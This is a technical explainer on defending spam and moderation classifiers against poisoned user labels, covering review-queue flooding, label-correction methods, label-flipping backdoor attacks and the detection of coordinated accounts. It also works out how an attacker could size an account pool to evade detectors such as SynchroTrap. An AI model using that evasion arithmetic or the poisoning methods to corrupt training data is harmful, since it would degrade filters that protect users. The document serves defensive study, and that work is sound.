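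Some of the verdicts may have come from software rather than people. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* described a player whose own software had reviewed 14,782 cases over two years, of which 14,515 ended in a ban. The software had learned from earlier successful reports. If many volunteers used programs like this, VACnet would be learning from other models' guesses. An attacker who got enough accounts into the volunteer pool could also falsify verdicts directly, so a platform needs to score and check volunteers much as it does reporters.

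### Flooding and steering the review queue

Under triage, false reports never enter the training data, but they can use up the reviewers' time. Suppose reviewers can decide 1,000 items a day. Honest users report 800, of which 200 break the rules, and the reviewers find all 200. An attacker then reports 9,200 harmless items. If the reviewers choose at random from the 10,000 reported items, they will reach only about 20 of the 200 violations. The share of reviewed items that break the rules falls from 25% to 2%.

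The reviewers may also miss some of the violations they do reach. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations* (2026) describes the *prevalence effect*, in which people looking for something rare answer "no" more often and overlook more real cases. The paper's example is rare blood cells, but a flood of false reports makes violations rare among reports too.

Sorting the queue by number of reports gives only partial protection. If most honestly reported items get two or three reports, 60 accounts limited to 20 reports a day each could still put four reports on each of 300 harmless items and push them to the front. Sorting by something other than reports makes this attack harder. *QUEST* (2021), a study of review queues at Facebook, mentions a system that forecasts how popular a post will become and suggests using its forecasts to order the queue. An attacker would then have to fake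 interest in the harmless posts as well as complaints about them.

Volunteer moderators on Reddit differ in what they review first. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) found that some started with user reports because these were more likely to reflect real concerns, some cleared the most obvious cases first, and a handful followed no order and just aimed to empty the queue. Moderators who start with user reports are the most exposed to a flood of them.

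An attacker can also bias reviewed labels without filling the queue, by choosing which posts to report. Suppose honest reviewers wrongly remove 5% of the acceptable posts they review, regardless of which community the posts come from. If rivals report 1,000 acceptable posts from one community and only 100 from a similar one, reviewers will wrongly remove about 50 posts from the first and 5 from the second. A model trained on these decisions gets ten times as many false examples of abuse from the targeted community.

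A spammer can also exploit reviewers' correct decisions. He might send 500 harmless newsletters with the layout and links he plans to use in a later scam, then have his accounts report them all. Reviewers would correctly approve the newsletters, and the model would learn that the layout and links are signs of good mail. To limit this, the platform can cap how many training examples come from one sender or one group of reporters, including examples that reviewers approved.

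### How many reviewers does an item need?

*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA, a system Facebook built to combine decisions from several reviewers. CLARA estimates how common each label is, how often each reviewer confuses one label with another, and how likely each item's label is to be correct. This is close to Dawid and Skene's method, but it estimates the reliability of appointed reviewers instead of anonymous reporters, and it can treat a machine-learning model's score as another reviewer's decision. Facebook asks for another review only when CLARA's confidence in a decision is too low.

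The benefit depends on how common violations are. Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time and reviewers make errors independently. The table gives the probability that an item breaks the rules after one or more reviewers in a row have said it does, before and after the flood in the earlier example.

| Reviewers who called it a violation | 25% of the queue breaks the rules | 2% of the queue breaks the rules |
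|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 16% |
| 2 | 96% | 62% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 94% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% |

If the platform wants to be 95% sure before removing an item, the attacker's flood raises the number of reviewers it needs per violation from two to four, in addition to hiding most of the real violations. One "acceptable" decision is enough both before and after the flood, so a system that stops requesting reviews once it reaches the required confidence can save a lot of work.

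Nguyen and colleagues found that, in live use, CLARA could save up to 20% of reviews compared with majority vote. The full paper, *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020), also reports that the system's estimates of the violation rate stayed unbiased when reviewer quality changed. The public example of the trade-off between accuracy and number of reviews used simulated answers and mistakes.

CLARA's weak point is that reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged this. The later *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model that predicted the true labels in public datasets 1% to 4% better than earlier methods. An attacker who writes posts that fall just inside a badly worded rule could still get the same wrong decision from every reviewer.

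### Training on both kinds of label

A mixed-label design uses the many reports that reviewers never get to. During training, the model adjusts itself to reduce

total loss = Σ loss on reviewed outcomes + *λ* × Σ loss on user labels,

where the *loss* is a penalty for predicting a label badly and *λ* is the weight of a user label compared with a reviewed one. If *λ* = 0.01, a reviewed outcome counts as much as 100 user labels. But a platform with 10,000 reviewed outcomes and a million user labels would still be giving both kinds equal influence overall.

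In the example with 60 false "not spam" votes and 40 spam reports, a low *λ* doesn't change the outcome if no reviewer has seen the campaign. The false votes count for 0.6 and the true ones for 0.4, so the campaign still goes into training mainly as good mail. If a reviewer labels one copy as spam, the spam label leads by 1.4 to 0.6, and the spammer would need 141 votes to win instead of 41. He can avoid this by splitting his mail into many small campaigns, most of which no reviewer will see.

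For campaigns that reviewers have seen, the platform could replace the user labels with the reviewer's decision, so that no number of votes could outweigh it. But a single reviewer's mistake would also override any number of honest votes, so this rule works best when the platform sends an item back for another review if many trusted users disagree.

### Predicting what a reviewer would decide

In a prediction design, the model learns how much weight to give reports by predicting the outcome of moderator review. Its inputs might include the number of reports, the reasons given, the age of the accounts and the reporters' trust scores. If reviewers have usually found nothing wrong after 60 reports from new accounts, the model learns to give that pattern little weight.

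Etienne and Çelebi, both employees of Meta, studied whether reports carry enough information for this. They labelled 8,975 items that Facebook and Instagram users in France, Britain and the United States had reported as false news in June 2020. By the strictest measure the reports were poor, because fact-checkers had confirmed only 7% of the items as false. But fact-checkers hadn't reviewed everything, and many reports were useful in other ways:

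| Type of reported item | Share |
|---|---|
| Fact-checkers confirmed it as false news | 7% |
| It made a claim that could be false | 35% |
| It broke, or probably broke, a different rule, such as the one against spam | 20% |
| The report was doubtful but possibly relevant | 3% |
| The report was probably irrelevant, such as a complaint about an opinion or a couple's photo | 34% |

Etienne and Çelebi concluded from the first three rows that 62% of the items were likely to be relevant to moderators. This estimate is generous to the reporters, because the researchers assumed good faith whenever an item contained a disputable claim. They acknowledged that some people probably reported true claims they disliked.

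They then trained a classifier on 4,056 Instagram items, using only the number of reports in each of ten categories, such as false news, spam, nudity and harassment. They measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the relevant items and raises few false alarms. The classifier scored 0.56 at finding disputable claims and 0.63 at finding items that users had reported under the wrong category. The second score was 0.84 on French items, many of which were spam. These results are encouraging given such limited inputs, but the test set had only about 400 items. The classifier also predicted the researchers' own labels rather than moderators' decisions, so the study tests only part of a prediction design.

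Facebook has also used reports as signals on its live service. According to the summary of a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, the company tracked trends in reports by country, type of content and method of attack to find new spam attacks, then fed the findings back into its automated systems. The summary gives no error rates.

Under a prediction design, an attacker can imitate the reports that reviewers have usually upheld. Report counts are easy to fake. In Etienne and Çelebi's data, one Instagram user sent 1,175 reports about just 37 items. This user was probably sincere, because fact-checkers had confirmed eight of the ten items that the researchers sampled, but an attacker could also report the same items repeatedly to make one account's reports look like many people's. Counting reporters instead of reports prevents this. Etienne and Çelebi concluded that reporters' credibility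 would predict false news better than the number of reports.

The attacker can also make a model discount honest reports, without fooling any reviewer. Suppose reviewers uphold 500 of every 1,000 honest reports. If the attacker adds 4,000 reports on harmless posts and reviewers reject them all, the share upheld falls from 50% to 10%. A model that can't tell the attacker's accounts from the rest would learn that a report is weak evidence of a violation, and would then give low priority to honest reports about the attacker's next campaign. Inputs that distinguish reporters, such as account age and past accuracy, make this attack much harder.

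### Testing a model before release

A trusted set can also stop a bad model from going live. Bursztein recommended a curated test, which he called a "golden dataset". It should include both known attacks and normal content, in proportions that match what the service receives. A poisoned model that has started to approve a well-known type of spam will fail the test.

Like the validation mail in RONI, the set can only reveal errors on the types of item it contains, so the platform needs to keep adding recent items. It should also keep them out of the training data, because a model may memorise the answers.

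Bursztein suggested comparing the new model with the old one in a *dark launch*, in which both models score live messages but only the old model's decisions take effect. He also suggested trying the new model on part of the traffic or running it on past messages. A dark launch is safer than a partial release because nobody receives mail that only the new model would have let through.

Operators have to look at which decisions changed as well as how many. If a service handles 100 million messages a day, a campaign of 10,000 is 0.01% of the total, and ordinary retraining could easily change more decisions than that. Grouping the changes by campaign would make the attack easier to see, because all 10,000 copies of one message would have moved from the spam folder to the inbox. A reviewer could then check a single copy.

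The comparison also fails if the old model already let the campaign through and false votes merely stopped the new one from learning to block it, because the two models then agree. An attacker could also shift the model a little in each round. Comparing each new model with a much older one, as well as with its predecessor, would help detect such slow changes. Bursztein's advice draws on Google's live services, but he published no figures on how often these checks stopped a poisoned model.

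### Correcting user labels with a few trusted ones

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used a trusted set to estimate how user labels go wrong and to correct for it during training. They call the method *gold loss correction*:

1. Train a model on the untrusted labels, so that it learns to predict what label users would give an item.
2. Run it on the trusted items, and average its predictions separately for each true label.
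3. Put these averages in a table, the *corruption matrix*.
4. Train a second model to predict the true label, using the matrix to convert its predictions into expected user labels before comparing them with the untrusted labels. Compare its predictions for trusted items directly with the trusted labels.

If *A*ᵢ is the set of trusted items whose true label is *i*, and *p*(*j* | *x*) is the first model's probability that users would give item *x* the label *j*, the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix is

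*C*ᵢⱼ = (1 / |*A*ᵢ|) × Σ *p*(*j* | *x*), over all *x* in *A*ᵢ.

Suppose a platform has a trusted set of 50 spam messages and 50 good ones, and the first model's average predictions are:

| True label | Users say "spam" | Users say "not spam" |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the second model thinks that a message is spam with probability *q*, it should expect users to call it spam with probability

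0.7*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*).

For a type of message that users call spam 64% of the time, the corrected model gives *q* = 0.9, while an uncorrected model would settle on 0.64. For messages with 40 spam reports and 60 "not spam" votes, the corrected model gives *q* = 0.5, because it has learned that users often mark spam as good but rarely mark good mail as spam.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on standard image and text datasets with simulated false labels. In the results below, the trusted set was 5% of the training data, and the corruption moved labels from one class to another. Each figure is roughly the average error rate over 11 levels of corruption, from 0% to 100% false labels.

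| Collection | Trained on trusted labels only | Trained on all labels, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.6% | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 36.9% | 49.2% | 25.2% |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 45.4% | 50.2% | 24.9% |

The correction beat both alternatives by a wide margin, partly because these averages include cases in which most labels were false. When nearly every label is wrong in the same way, the model can learn to reverse them from a few trusted examples.

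The gains were smaller when the errors were less systematic. When a weak classifier supplied labels for CIFAR-10 that were right only 40% of the time, the correction reduced the error rate from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% trusted data, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the method on a million clothing photographs from online shops, which had real labelling errors. Human annotators had labelled 50,000 of the photographs. The method reached 80.67% accuracy, compared with 79.03% for a similar correction that estimated the matrix without trusted labels. This is the best evidence for how the method handles natural mistakes, but none of the errors were deliberate attacks.

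### Attacks that an average error rate misses

The corruption matrix has only one error rate for each pair of labels, so it treats all spam alike. That is a poor description of a spammer who wants to protect one campaign. Suppose users mislabel 5% of spam and 2% of good mail overall, but false votes make up 60% of the votes on his campaign. The formula then becomes

0.95*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*) = 0.40,

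which gives *q* = 0.41. The corrected model still calls the campaign good, because the matrix shows that user labels are nearly always reliable. A platform could estimate a separate matrix for each kind of message or group of reporters, but 50 trusted messages for each of 200 groups would take 10,000 reviews.

Such attacks are also hard to detect from overall accuracy. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker who picks a small group of similar items and adds falsely labeled items from that group, leaving the model's performance on everything else largely intact. In an experiment with simulated poison in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), simple label flipping cut a classifier's accuracy on one small cluster to 2.8%. The attack weakened as the target group grew, so it suits a spammer with one campaign better than someone who wants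 to let all spam through.

Damage from poisoned labels can be hard to notice. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested FLIP, an attack that changes the labels of training images but not the images themselves. With 3% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, the model's ordinary accuracy fell by about three points. But when the attacker added a faint pattern to images from one class, the model put 99.7% of them in the class the attacker wanted. FLIP's attacker can study all the images and then choose any 1,500 of the 50,000 labels to change, which is far more control than most spammers have.

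Dey and Islam tested whether a defender with no trusted data could remove such labels. One check compared each label with those of the most similar images. When they measured similarity with a model trained on the poisoned labels, the check ranked a false label as more suspicious than a correct one with probability 0.546, hardly better than guessing. With a public model that had not been trained on those labels, the probability rose to 0.967. A spam filter could do the same by using a text model trained on other data to find similar messages. But if false votes have mislabelled every copy of a campaign, each copy's nearest neighbours carry the same false label, and the check will not flag it.

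In the easiest of four tests, their best fixed defence removed the attack by deleting 6% of the training data. In the other three, about a quarter of the attack remained. A rival method ranked false labels better in two of the four tests but left more than twice as much attack success after retraining. An operator should therefore judge a defence by retraining the model and testing it on reviewed items of the kind under attack.

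### When the trusted set is wrong

All these uses of a trusted set depend on the set being correct. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that many defences need a trusted set smaller than 1% of the training data, but it must be very pure. *SAGE* recounts that five such defences failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One did worse than random selection after a single poisoned image got into a set of 100.

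Labels from professional annotators are not always safe. In the same tests, 48 annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images when the attacker had altered the image slightly and left the label correct. Moderators should be better at catching false "not spam" votes, because they can read the message and see that the label is wrong.

*SAGE* uses a small set in which experts have marked some examples as clean and others as poisoned, so the set doesn't have to be entirely clean. It flags a training example that looks more like the poisoned examples than the clean ones. In simulated attacks on CIFAR-10 that needed no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. However, these attacks used altered images rather than false votes.

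### What nobody reports

Moderator-reviewed labels come from a biased sample of posts if moderators see only what users report. Suppose a service has a million posts, of which 20,000 are abusive. Users report 5,000 of the abusive posts and 5,000 harmless ones. Moderators who check every report will find that half of the reported posts are abusive, although only 2% of all posts are. They won't see the other 15,000 abusive posts. If the platform treats unreviewed posts as acceptable during training, it will mislabel those 15,000 as acceptable, three times the number it correctly labels as abusive.

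Unreported abuse may also differ from what users report. Members of a closed group who share abusive posts have no reason to report each other, so the model may never get an example of what they post. Etienne and Çelebi describe a related problem in fact-checking. Fact-checkers review only items that have received a certain level of attention, and their ratings help train the algorithms that select more items for them.

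An error can persist in such a loop. If reviewers wrongly approve a new kind of scam, the next model learns to pass it and sends them fewer examples, so they have fewer chances to notice the mistake. CLARA can use a model's score as an extra reviewer, which could make this worse if that model learned from the same wrong decisions. To break the loop, some items have to be chosen for review independently of reports and the model, and reviewers should not see the reports or the model's score before they decide.

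A platform can then correct the picture by giving more weight to items that had less chance of review. In the same example, suppose it reviews half the 10,000 reported posts and a random one in 1,000 of the other 990,000. It should find about 2,500 abusive posts in the first group and 15 in the second. Each reported post stands for 2 and each unreported one for 1,000, so the estimate is

2 × 2,500 + 1,000 × 15 = 20,000,

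which is the true total. The estimate is rough, because finding 20 unreported posts instead of 15 would add 5,000 to it. It is also possible only if the platform recorded why each post came up for review.

### How large a random sample has to be

A random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody complained about, measures how often the model is wrong. Facebook samples content in a similar way to estimate what share of the posts that people see break its rules. For an error rate *p* and a margin of error *E*, the number of items needed for 95% confidence is about

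*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*².

To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, a platform needs

*n* = 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

reviews, which would turn up about 60 errors. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point would take four times as many. If the platform wants the same precision for each of ten languages, it needs about 30,000 reviews, because an overall rate of 2% could hide a much higher rate in one of them.

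The reviewers' own mistakes also affect the result. Suppose they miss 10% of the model's errors and wrongly call 1% of its correct decisions errors. With a true error rate of 2%, they would report

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.8%.

Most of the difference comes from the correct decisions, because there are many more of them. If the platform knows both rates, it can calculate the true figure. It can estimate the rates by sending some items to several experienced reviewers.

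A random sample of this size would probably miss the spammer's campaign. From 100 million messages, the sample would contain an average of 0.3 of his 10,000 copies. The chance of it containing any is 26%, and a single copy would look like an ordinary mistake. The platform can also draw a separate sample from the campaigns where false votes would have had an effect. If user labels changed the verdict on 1,000 campaigns in a day, moderators could check one message from each, including the spammer's, in only 1,000 reviews.

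## Can coordinated accounts be caught by the pattern of their reports?

Each of the spammer's 60 accounts can look like it belongs to an ordinary user who moved one message out of the spam folder. *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2015) notes that one operator may create dozens to thousands of fake accounts, and that any one of them may look legitimate on first inspection because it has a real-sounding name or a believable profile. A hijacked account looks even more legitimate, because most of its history comes from its real owner. The group is harder to disguise, because if the same 60 accounts vote "not spam" on the same 20 campaigns in a month, the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

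Suppose a mail service has a million honest accounts, and each votes "not spam" on 10 of the month's 10,000 campaigns, chosen at random. These accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and in some pairs both accounts will, by chance, have voted on some of the same campaigns.

| Campaigns in common | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 million |
| 3 | 43,000 |
| 4 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

On a service of this size, two shared campaigns are no evidence that accounts are coordinated, but five would be remarkable if users chose at random. Real users don't choose at random, and thousands of them may rescue the same popular newsletter from the spam folder, so a platform should give a shared target less weight when many accounts have voted on it. It can also check whether the votes came at the same times or from the same networks.

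### From votes to clusters

A detector of this kind works in five steps:

1. List every vote in some period, with the account, the target and the time. The target can be a mail campaign, a sender's address or a reported post.
2. Draw a graph, a network of points and lines, with a line from each account to each target it voted on.
3. Measure the overlap between accounts that share a target.
4. Link the pairs whose overlap is above a threshold, and group linked accounts into clusters.
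5. Discount or remove the labels from any cluster that is too large to be a coincidence.

A common measure of overlap is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of targets two accounts share divided by the number of targets that either of them has. If one account voted on 8 campaigns and another on 7, and 6 of these were the same, the similarity is

6 / (8 + 7 − 6) = 0.67.

Two honest users with 5 and 4 votes who happen to share one newsletter would score only 1 / 8, or 0.13.

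The platform can make the measure stricter by counting a shared campaign as a match only if the two accounts voted within an hour of each other. If the first two accounts did so on only 4 of their 6 shared campaigns, their similarity falls to 4 / (8 + 7 − 4) = 0.36, and the platform has to lower the threshold too.

Hijacked accounts are somewhat harder to catch because their owners' own votes make them look less alike. Suppose two accounts cast the same 6 false votes. If the spammer created both for that purpose, their similarity is 1. If they are hijacked, and each owner has also cast 12 votes on unrelated mail, their similarity is 6 / 30, or 0.2.

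Once a platform has found a cluster, it can delete the labels or count the cluster as one vote, as in the grouping methods that Berti-Equille tested on AI systems. *Anti-Collusive Vote Weighting*, a patent application, proposes a milder method that measures how often users have cast identical votes on the same items or topics and gives less weight to those who agree too often. The application is not evidence that a platform used the method.

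The detector only has to find enough accounts to leave the false votes in the minority. With 60 false votes against 40 honest reports, removing 21 false votes is enough. If the spammer uses 120 accounts against the same 40 reports, the platform has to find 81.

### False "not spam" votes at a webmail provider

Ramachandran and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Yahoo and elsewhere looked for coordinated accounts in four months of voting records from a large webmail provider. Spammers were using bots (automated programs) to control large numbers of hijacked accounts. The accounts sent spam and also voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in their own mailboxes, which the researchers called a *vote gaming attack*. The false votes let the spammers' network addresses keep sending spam for longer.

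Detection methods at the time could not find these accounts. Clustering methods looked for bots that sent spam from hijacked accounts, and a bot that mostly votes may send too little to stand out. Ramachandran (2011) found in his doctoral dissertation, *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, that lists of bad network addresses could not keep up with spam from addresses not seen before.

The dissertation argues for looking at coordination instead, because a bot can't act independently of the others in its *botnet*, a network of infected computers controlled by one party. A spammer can move to a new address in minutes, but the machines still have to work on the same job, so one of Ramachandran's other systems, SpamTracker, groups senders by the set of domains they send mail to. For the false votes, he and his colleagues developed a clustering method that could handle the volume of a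 large provider.

The method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. A false positive rate is usually the share of innocent accounts flagged by mistake. If the method examined 100 million innocent accounts, it would have flagged 170,000 of them, about 15% of the 1.1 million. If the 0.17% is instead a share of the flagged accounts, only about 1,900 were innocent. The study's abstract doesn't specify which meaning applies, or how the researchers decided that an account was innocent. The difference matters most if the provider plans to suspend the accounts, because losing a mailbox affects an honest user far more than losing the weight of a few votes, which they will probably never notice.

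Ramachandran and colleagues rated their method nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods designed to catch spam bots. This is good evidence that vote gaming needs its own detector, but weaker evidence of how the method would compare with another one designed for votes.

The records came from real attacks on a live service, which makes this the most direct evidence that attackers use coordinated accounts to poison a spam filter's labels on a large scale. However, the headline results count accounts and don't show how much more spam the filter caught once the false votes were removed. A master's thesis, *A Study of Attacks on Collaborative Spam Filter*, used a simulated filter to compare the damage and cost of several attacks by false collaborators, and concluded that such filters are vulnerable. This supports the claim that false votes do harm, but it doesn't support any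 particular estimate of how much removing them would help.

### SynchroTrap at Facebook and Instagram

Facebook later ran a more general detector, SynchroTrap, on its live services. SynchroTrap looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same things at about the same time (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014, *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*).

In one case, Facebook caught a group of 450 accounts uploading spam photos to promote diet pills. Over a week, the accounts posted in bursts and switched among a small set of network addresses. The uploads of 450 randomly chosen normal users were much more spread out in time and came from far more addresses. In another case, on Instagram, accounts from a campaign of about 7,000 followed the same people in batches, with quiet periods in between.

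Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers synchronise their accounts partly because it is cheaper. Attackers have a limited number of machines, and an infected computer may go offline or be disinfected at any time. Their customers also set deadlines, such as a number of likes to be delivered within a few days. A spammer who votes for his own mail has a similar deadline, because a "not spam" vote helps him most while he is still sending the campaign.

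SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and a *constraint*, which is something the attacker can't easily vary, such as their network address or the page they have to promote. Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The system calculates the Jaccard similarity of two accounts from their matched actions over a longer period, such as a week. It then groups similar accounts into clusters and marks any cluster above a certain size as malicious.

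The constraint also makes the calculation possible. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs. SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share a constraint, treats each kind of activity separately, and processes the data in hourly or daily pieces before adding up the results. On 200 machines, a day's data took a few hours and a weekly summary took about 15 hours.

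In one month, SynchroTrap flagged more than two million accounts as malicious in 1,156 campaigns, an average of at least 1,700 accounts per campaign. That month's total was unusually high, since SynchroTrap caught about 274,000 accounts a week over its deployment of more than ten months. Security specialists examined a random sample of the flagged accounts and judged more than 99% of them malicious, a precision that implies fewer than about 20,000 of the two million were innocent.

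These results are strong for a live system and easier to interpret than the 0.17% in the webmail study. But precision doesn't measure how many malicious accounts the system missed, and nobody could draw a random sample of those. The campaigns also produced likes, follows and photos rather than abuse reports or spam votes. The method should also work on reports, because each report has an account, a time and a target. X, for example, looks for correlated raters in Community Notes. But a reporting campaign with 60 accounts is much smaller than the campaigns SynchroTrap typically found, so the platform would need a lower size threshold to catch it.

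### How many accounts it takes to hide

A spammer who knows about the detector can use more accounts and have each one vote less often. Suppose he runs 20 campaigns in a month and wants 60 false votes on each, for a total of 1,200. For each campaign he picks 60 accounts at random from a larger pool. The platform links two accounts if they have voted on at least three of the same campaigns.

| Accounts in the pool | Average votes per account | Linked pairs | Links per account |
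|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 1,770 | 59 |
| 300 | 4 | about 1,900 | 13 |
| 600 | 2 | about 170 | 0.6 |
| 1,200, each used once | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With 300 accounts, most pairs share no more than one campaign, but the detector would still find the group. SynchroTrap uses *single-linkage* clustering, in which one strong link can bring an account into a cluster. An average of 13 links per account joins nearly all the accounts together, while an average below one forms only scattered pairs and small groups. The honest users in the first table would average about 0.09 links each under the same rule, so chance would not join them into a large cluster.

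The spammer therefore needs about 600 accounts instead of 60 to escape. The extra 540 would cost $54 at ten cents each or $2,700 at five dollars each, the illustrative prices used earlier. That might discourage a small operator, but it would probably not have stopped the spammer Boris Mizhen. Virus Bulletin reports that he agreed to pay Microsoft $2 million after a 2003 lawsuit and that Microsoft sued him again in 2010.

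The platform could respond by linking accounts that share as few as two campaigns. The 600 accounts would then have about 10 links each and form a cluster again. But the million honest users would have about 40 links each by chance, so the detector would put nearly all of them in one cluster.

Comparing the times of votes removes most of these chance links. If honest people vote at random times during the day, two votes on the same campaign come within an hour of each other only about 8% of the time. If the platform links two accounts only when their votes came within an hour of each other on each of the two campaigns they share, chance links fall from 40 per honest user to about 0.3. The spammer's accounts stay linked as long as they vote together, so to avoid detection he now has to spread their votes over time as well.

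Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits how fast an attacker can act, even with unlimited accounts. With a single target and a one-hour window, accounts must vote more than an hour apart to avoid any match, so 60 votes take about two and a half days however many accounts the spammer owns. Most recipients will have seen the mail by then. The real limit is looser, because the system ignores small clusters and allows some overlap.

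Such a limit protects training data less well than it protects a reputation score used to filter today's mail. If a filter retrains once a week, a spammer adding one vote an hour could give a campaign about 168 votes, about four times the 40 honest reports in the example. Those votes would come too late to help that campaign, but they could still train the next model to treat similar messages as good mail.

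### When real people report together

Honest people also act in groups. Suppose a charity sends a newsletter every Friday at noon, the filter keeps putting it in the spam folder, and sixty subscribers click "not spam" within the hour. After a few weeks, their reports share the same targets and times, and the same network address if they work in the same office, so nothing in the graph distinguishes them from the spammer's accounts.

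SynchroTrap relies on the observation that legitimate users do diverse things over time. Its examples support this by comparing attackers with randomly chosen users, who are mostly strangers to each other. A fan club, a congregation or an activist group would be a harder test.

Whether the platform flags the 60 subscribers depends partly on how it measures overlap. Cao and colleagues define one similarity for a single constraint and another for an account's activity as a whole. If the subscribers also vote on a lot of other mail, their overall similarity is low and the platform probably won't flag them. But the spammer can protect his accounts in the same way, by having them vote on other people's mail. Measuring similarity on the newsletter alone would remove this protection for both groups.

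Abuse reports raise the same difficulty in a more serious form. In 2021 Meta described a network in Vietnam that concentrated its false complaints on particular activists. Such a concentration should be easy to find, but a platform could not dismiss all the reporters as fake because of it. If the supporters of one of those activists had all reported an account that was threatening her, their reports would have shown much the same pattern.

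A moderator can tell useful groups of reporters from harmful ones by checking what they reported. Clustering makes this practical because the moderator can look at a few items per cluster instead of thousands of complaints. SynchroTrap detected 1,156 campaigns in a month, or about 39 a day. If the reported posts do break the rules, the group is useful and its reports should keep their weight, at least on that subject. If they don't, the platform has good reason to discard the group's labels and look at what else its members have reported.

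Until someone has reviewed the accounts, the platform can count the 60 newsletter subscribers' votes as one. That is unfair to them, and their newsletter may stay in the spam folder for another week, but the platform can restore the votes later. SynchroTrap's operators can also choose stricter settings, which Cao and colleagues say bring the false positive rate close to zero. With those settings, the platform will miss more groups that spread out their votes.

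### Catching the group after the model has trained

Detection from repeated behaviour is always somewhat late. A platform that waits until accounts have taken part in three campaigns together lets the first two through. Acting on the first shared vote wouldn't fix this, because 60 strangers who vote on one message look the same as 60 colluders working together for the first time.

The calculation adds a further delay. Suppose a group of accounts stands out only in SynchroTrap's weekly summary, which covers Monday to Sunday and takes another 15 hours to compute. A filter that retrains every night would have used Monday's false votes seven times before the results arrived the following Monday afternoon. If the platform kept a record of who sent the labels, it can then withdraw them, but it still has to retrain the model, and the spam has already reached people's inboxes.

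Holding back every label for a week would close this gap, but it would leave the filter a week behind on new spam. A compromise is to use spam reports immediately and hold back "not spam" votes when they would reverse the filter's verdict on a campaign. The charity's subscribers would wait longer for their newsletter, and a rival's false spam reports against the charity would still take effect immediately.

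## Does requiring agreement between opposed groups stop coordinated accounts?

A detector that looks for repeated behaviour can't identify a group until its members have acted together several times. A platform can weaken even a group's first vote by counting support only when it comes from people who usually disagree. Sixty accounts that always take the same side then gain little influence from their numbers, even if nobody has noticed that one person runs them.

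Community Notes, on the social network X, is the best-documented system of this kind. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X shows the note to everyone only if contributors with different points of view find it helpful. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings so that anyone can audit them. By the end of January 2025, contributors had submitted 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes.

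Each rating is a user label, and X combines the ratings into a status for the note. The method, called *bridging*, resists groups that visibly belong to one side. But one party can run accounts that only appear to disagree, and a group that wants to block a note only needs to look like one side.

### How the model separates quality from viewpoint

X counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core of its model as

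rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is the leniency of rater *u*, and *i*ₙ is the quality of note *n*. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ. If both have the same sign, the product raises the predicted rating.

X's software estimates each contributor's viewpoint from ratings rather than from stated beliefs. It chooses all the model's values together so that the predicted ratings come as close as possible to the real ones. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways end up with viewpoints of opposite signs. Selvam and colleagues say this scale typically corresponds to political orientation.

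A note needs a quality above 0.40 to earn "helpful" status. Suppose the raters' viewpoints are known, and that *μ* and every rater's leniency are each 0.17, about the average on X. A "helpful" rating then leaves 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 for the note's quality and viewpoint to explain, and a "not helpful" rating leaves 0 − 0.34 = −0.34. If we plot these remainders against the raters' viewpoints and fit a straight line, its slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height where the rater's viewpoint is zero is the note's quality.

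In these invented cases, everyone in group A has a viewpoint of −0.5 and everyone in group B has 0.5.

| Ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from A and 3 from B, all "helpful" | 0 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 3 from A "not helpful", 3 from B "helpful" | 1.0 | 0.16 | No |
| 3 from A "not helpful", 60 from B "helpful" | 1.0 | 0.16 | No |
| None from A, 60 from B "helpful" | 0.73 | 0.29 | No |

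In the second case, the line rises from −0.34 at group A to 0.66 at group B, so its height halfway between them is 0.16. Adding 57 more supporters from group B doesn't move the line, because it already passes through that group's ratings. A simple count would put support for the note at 95%.

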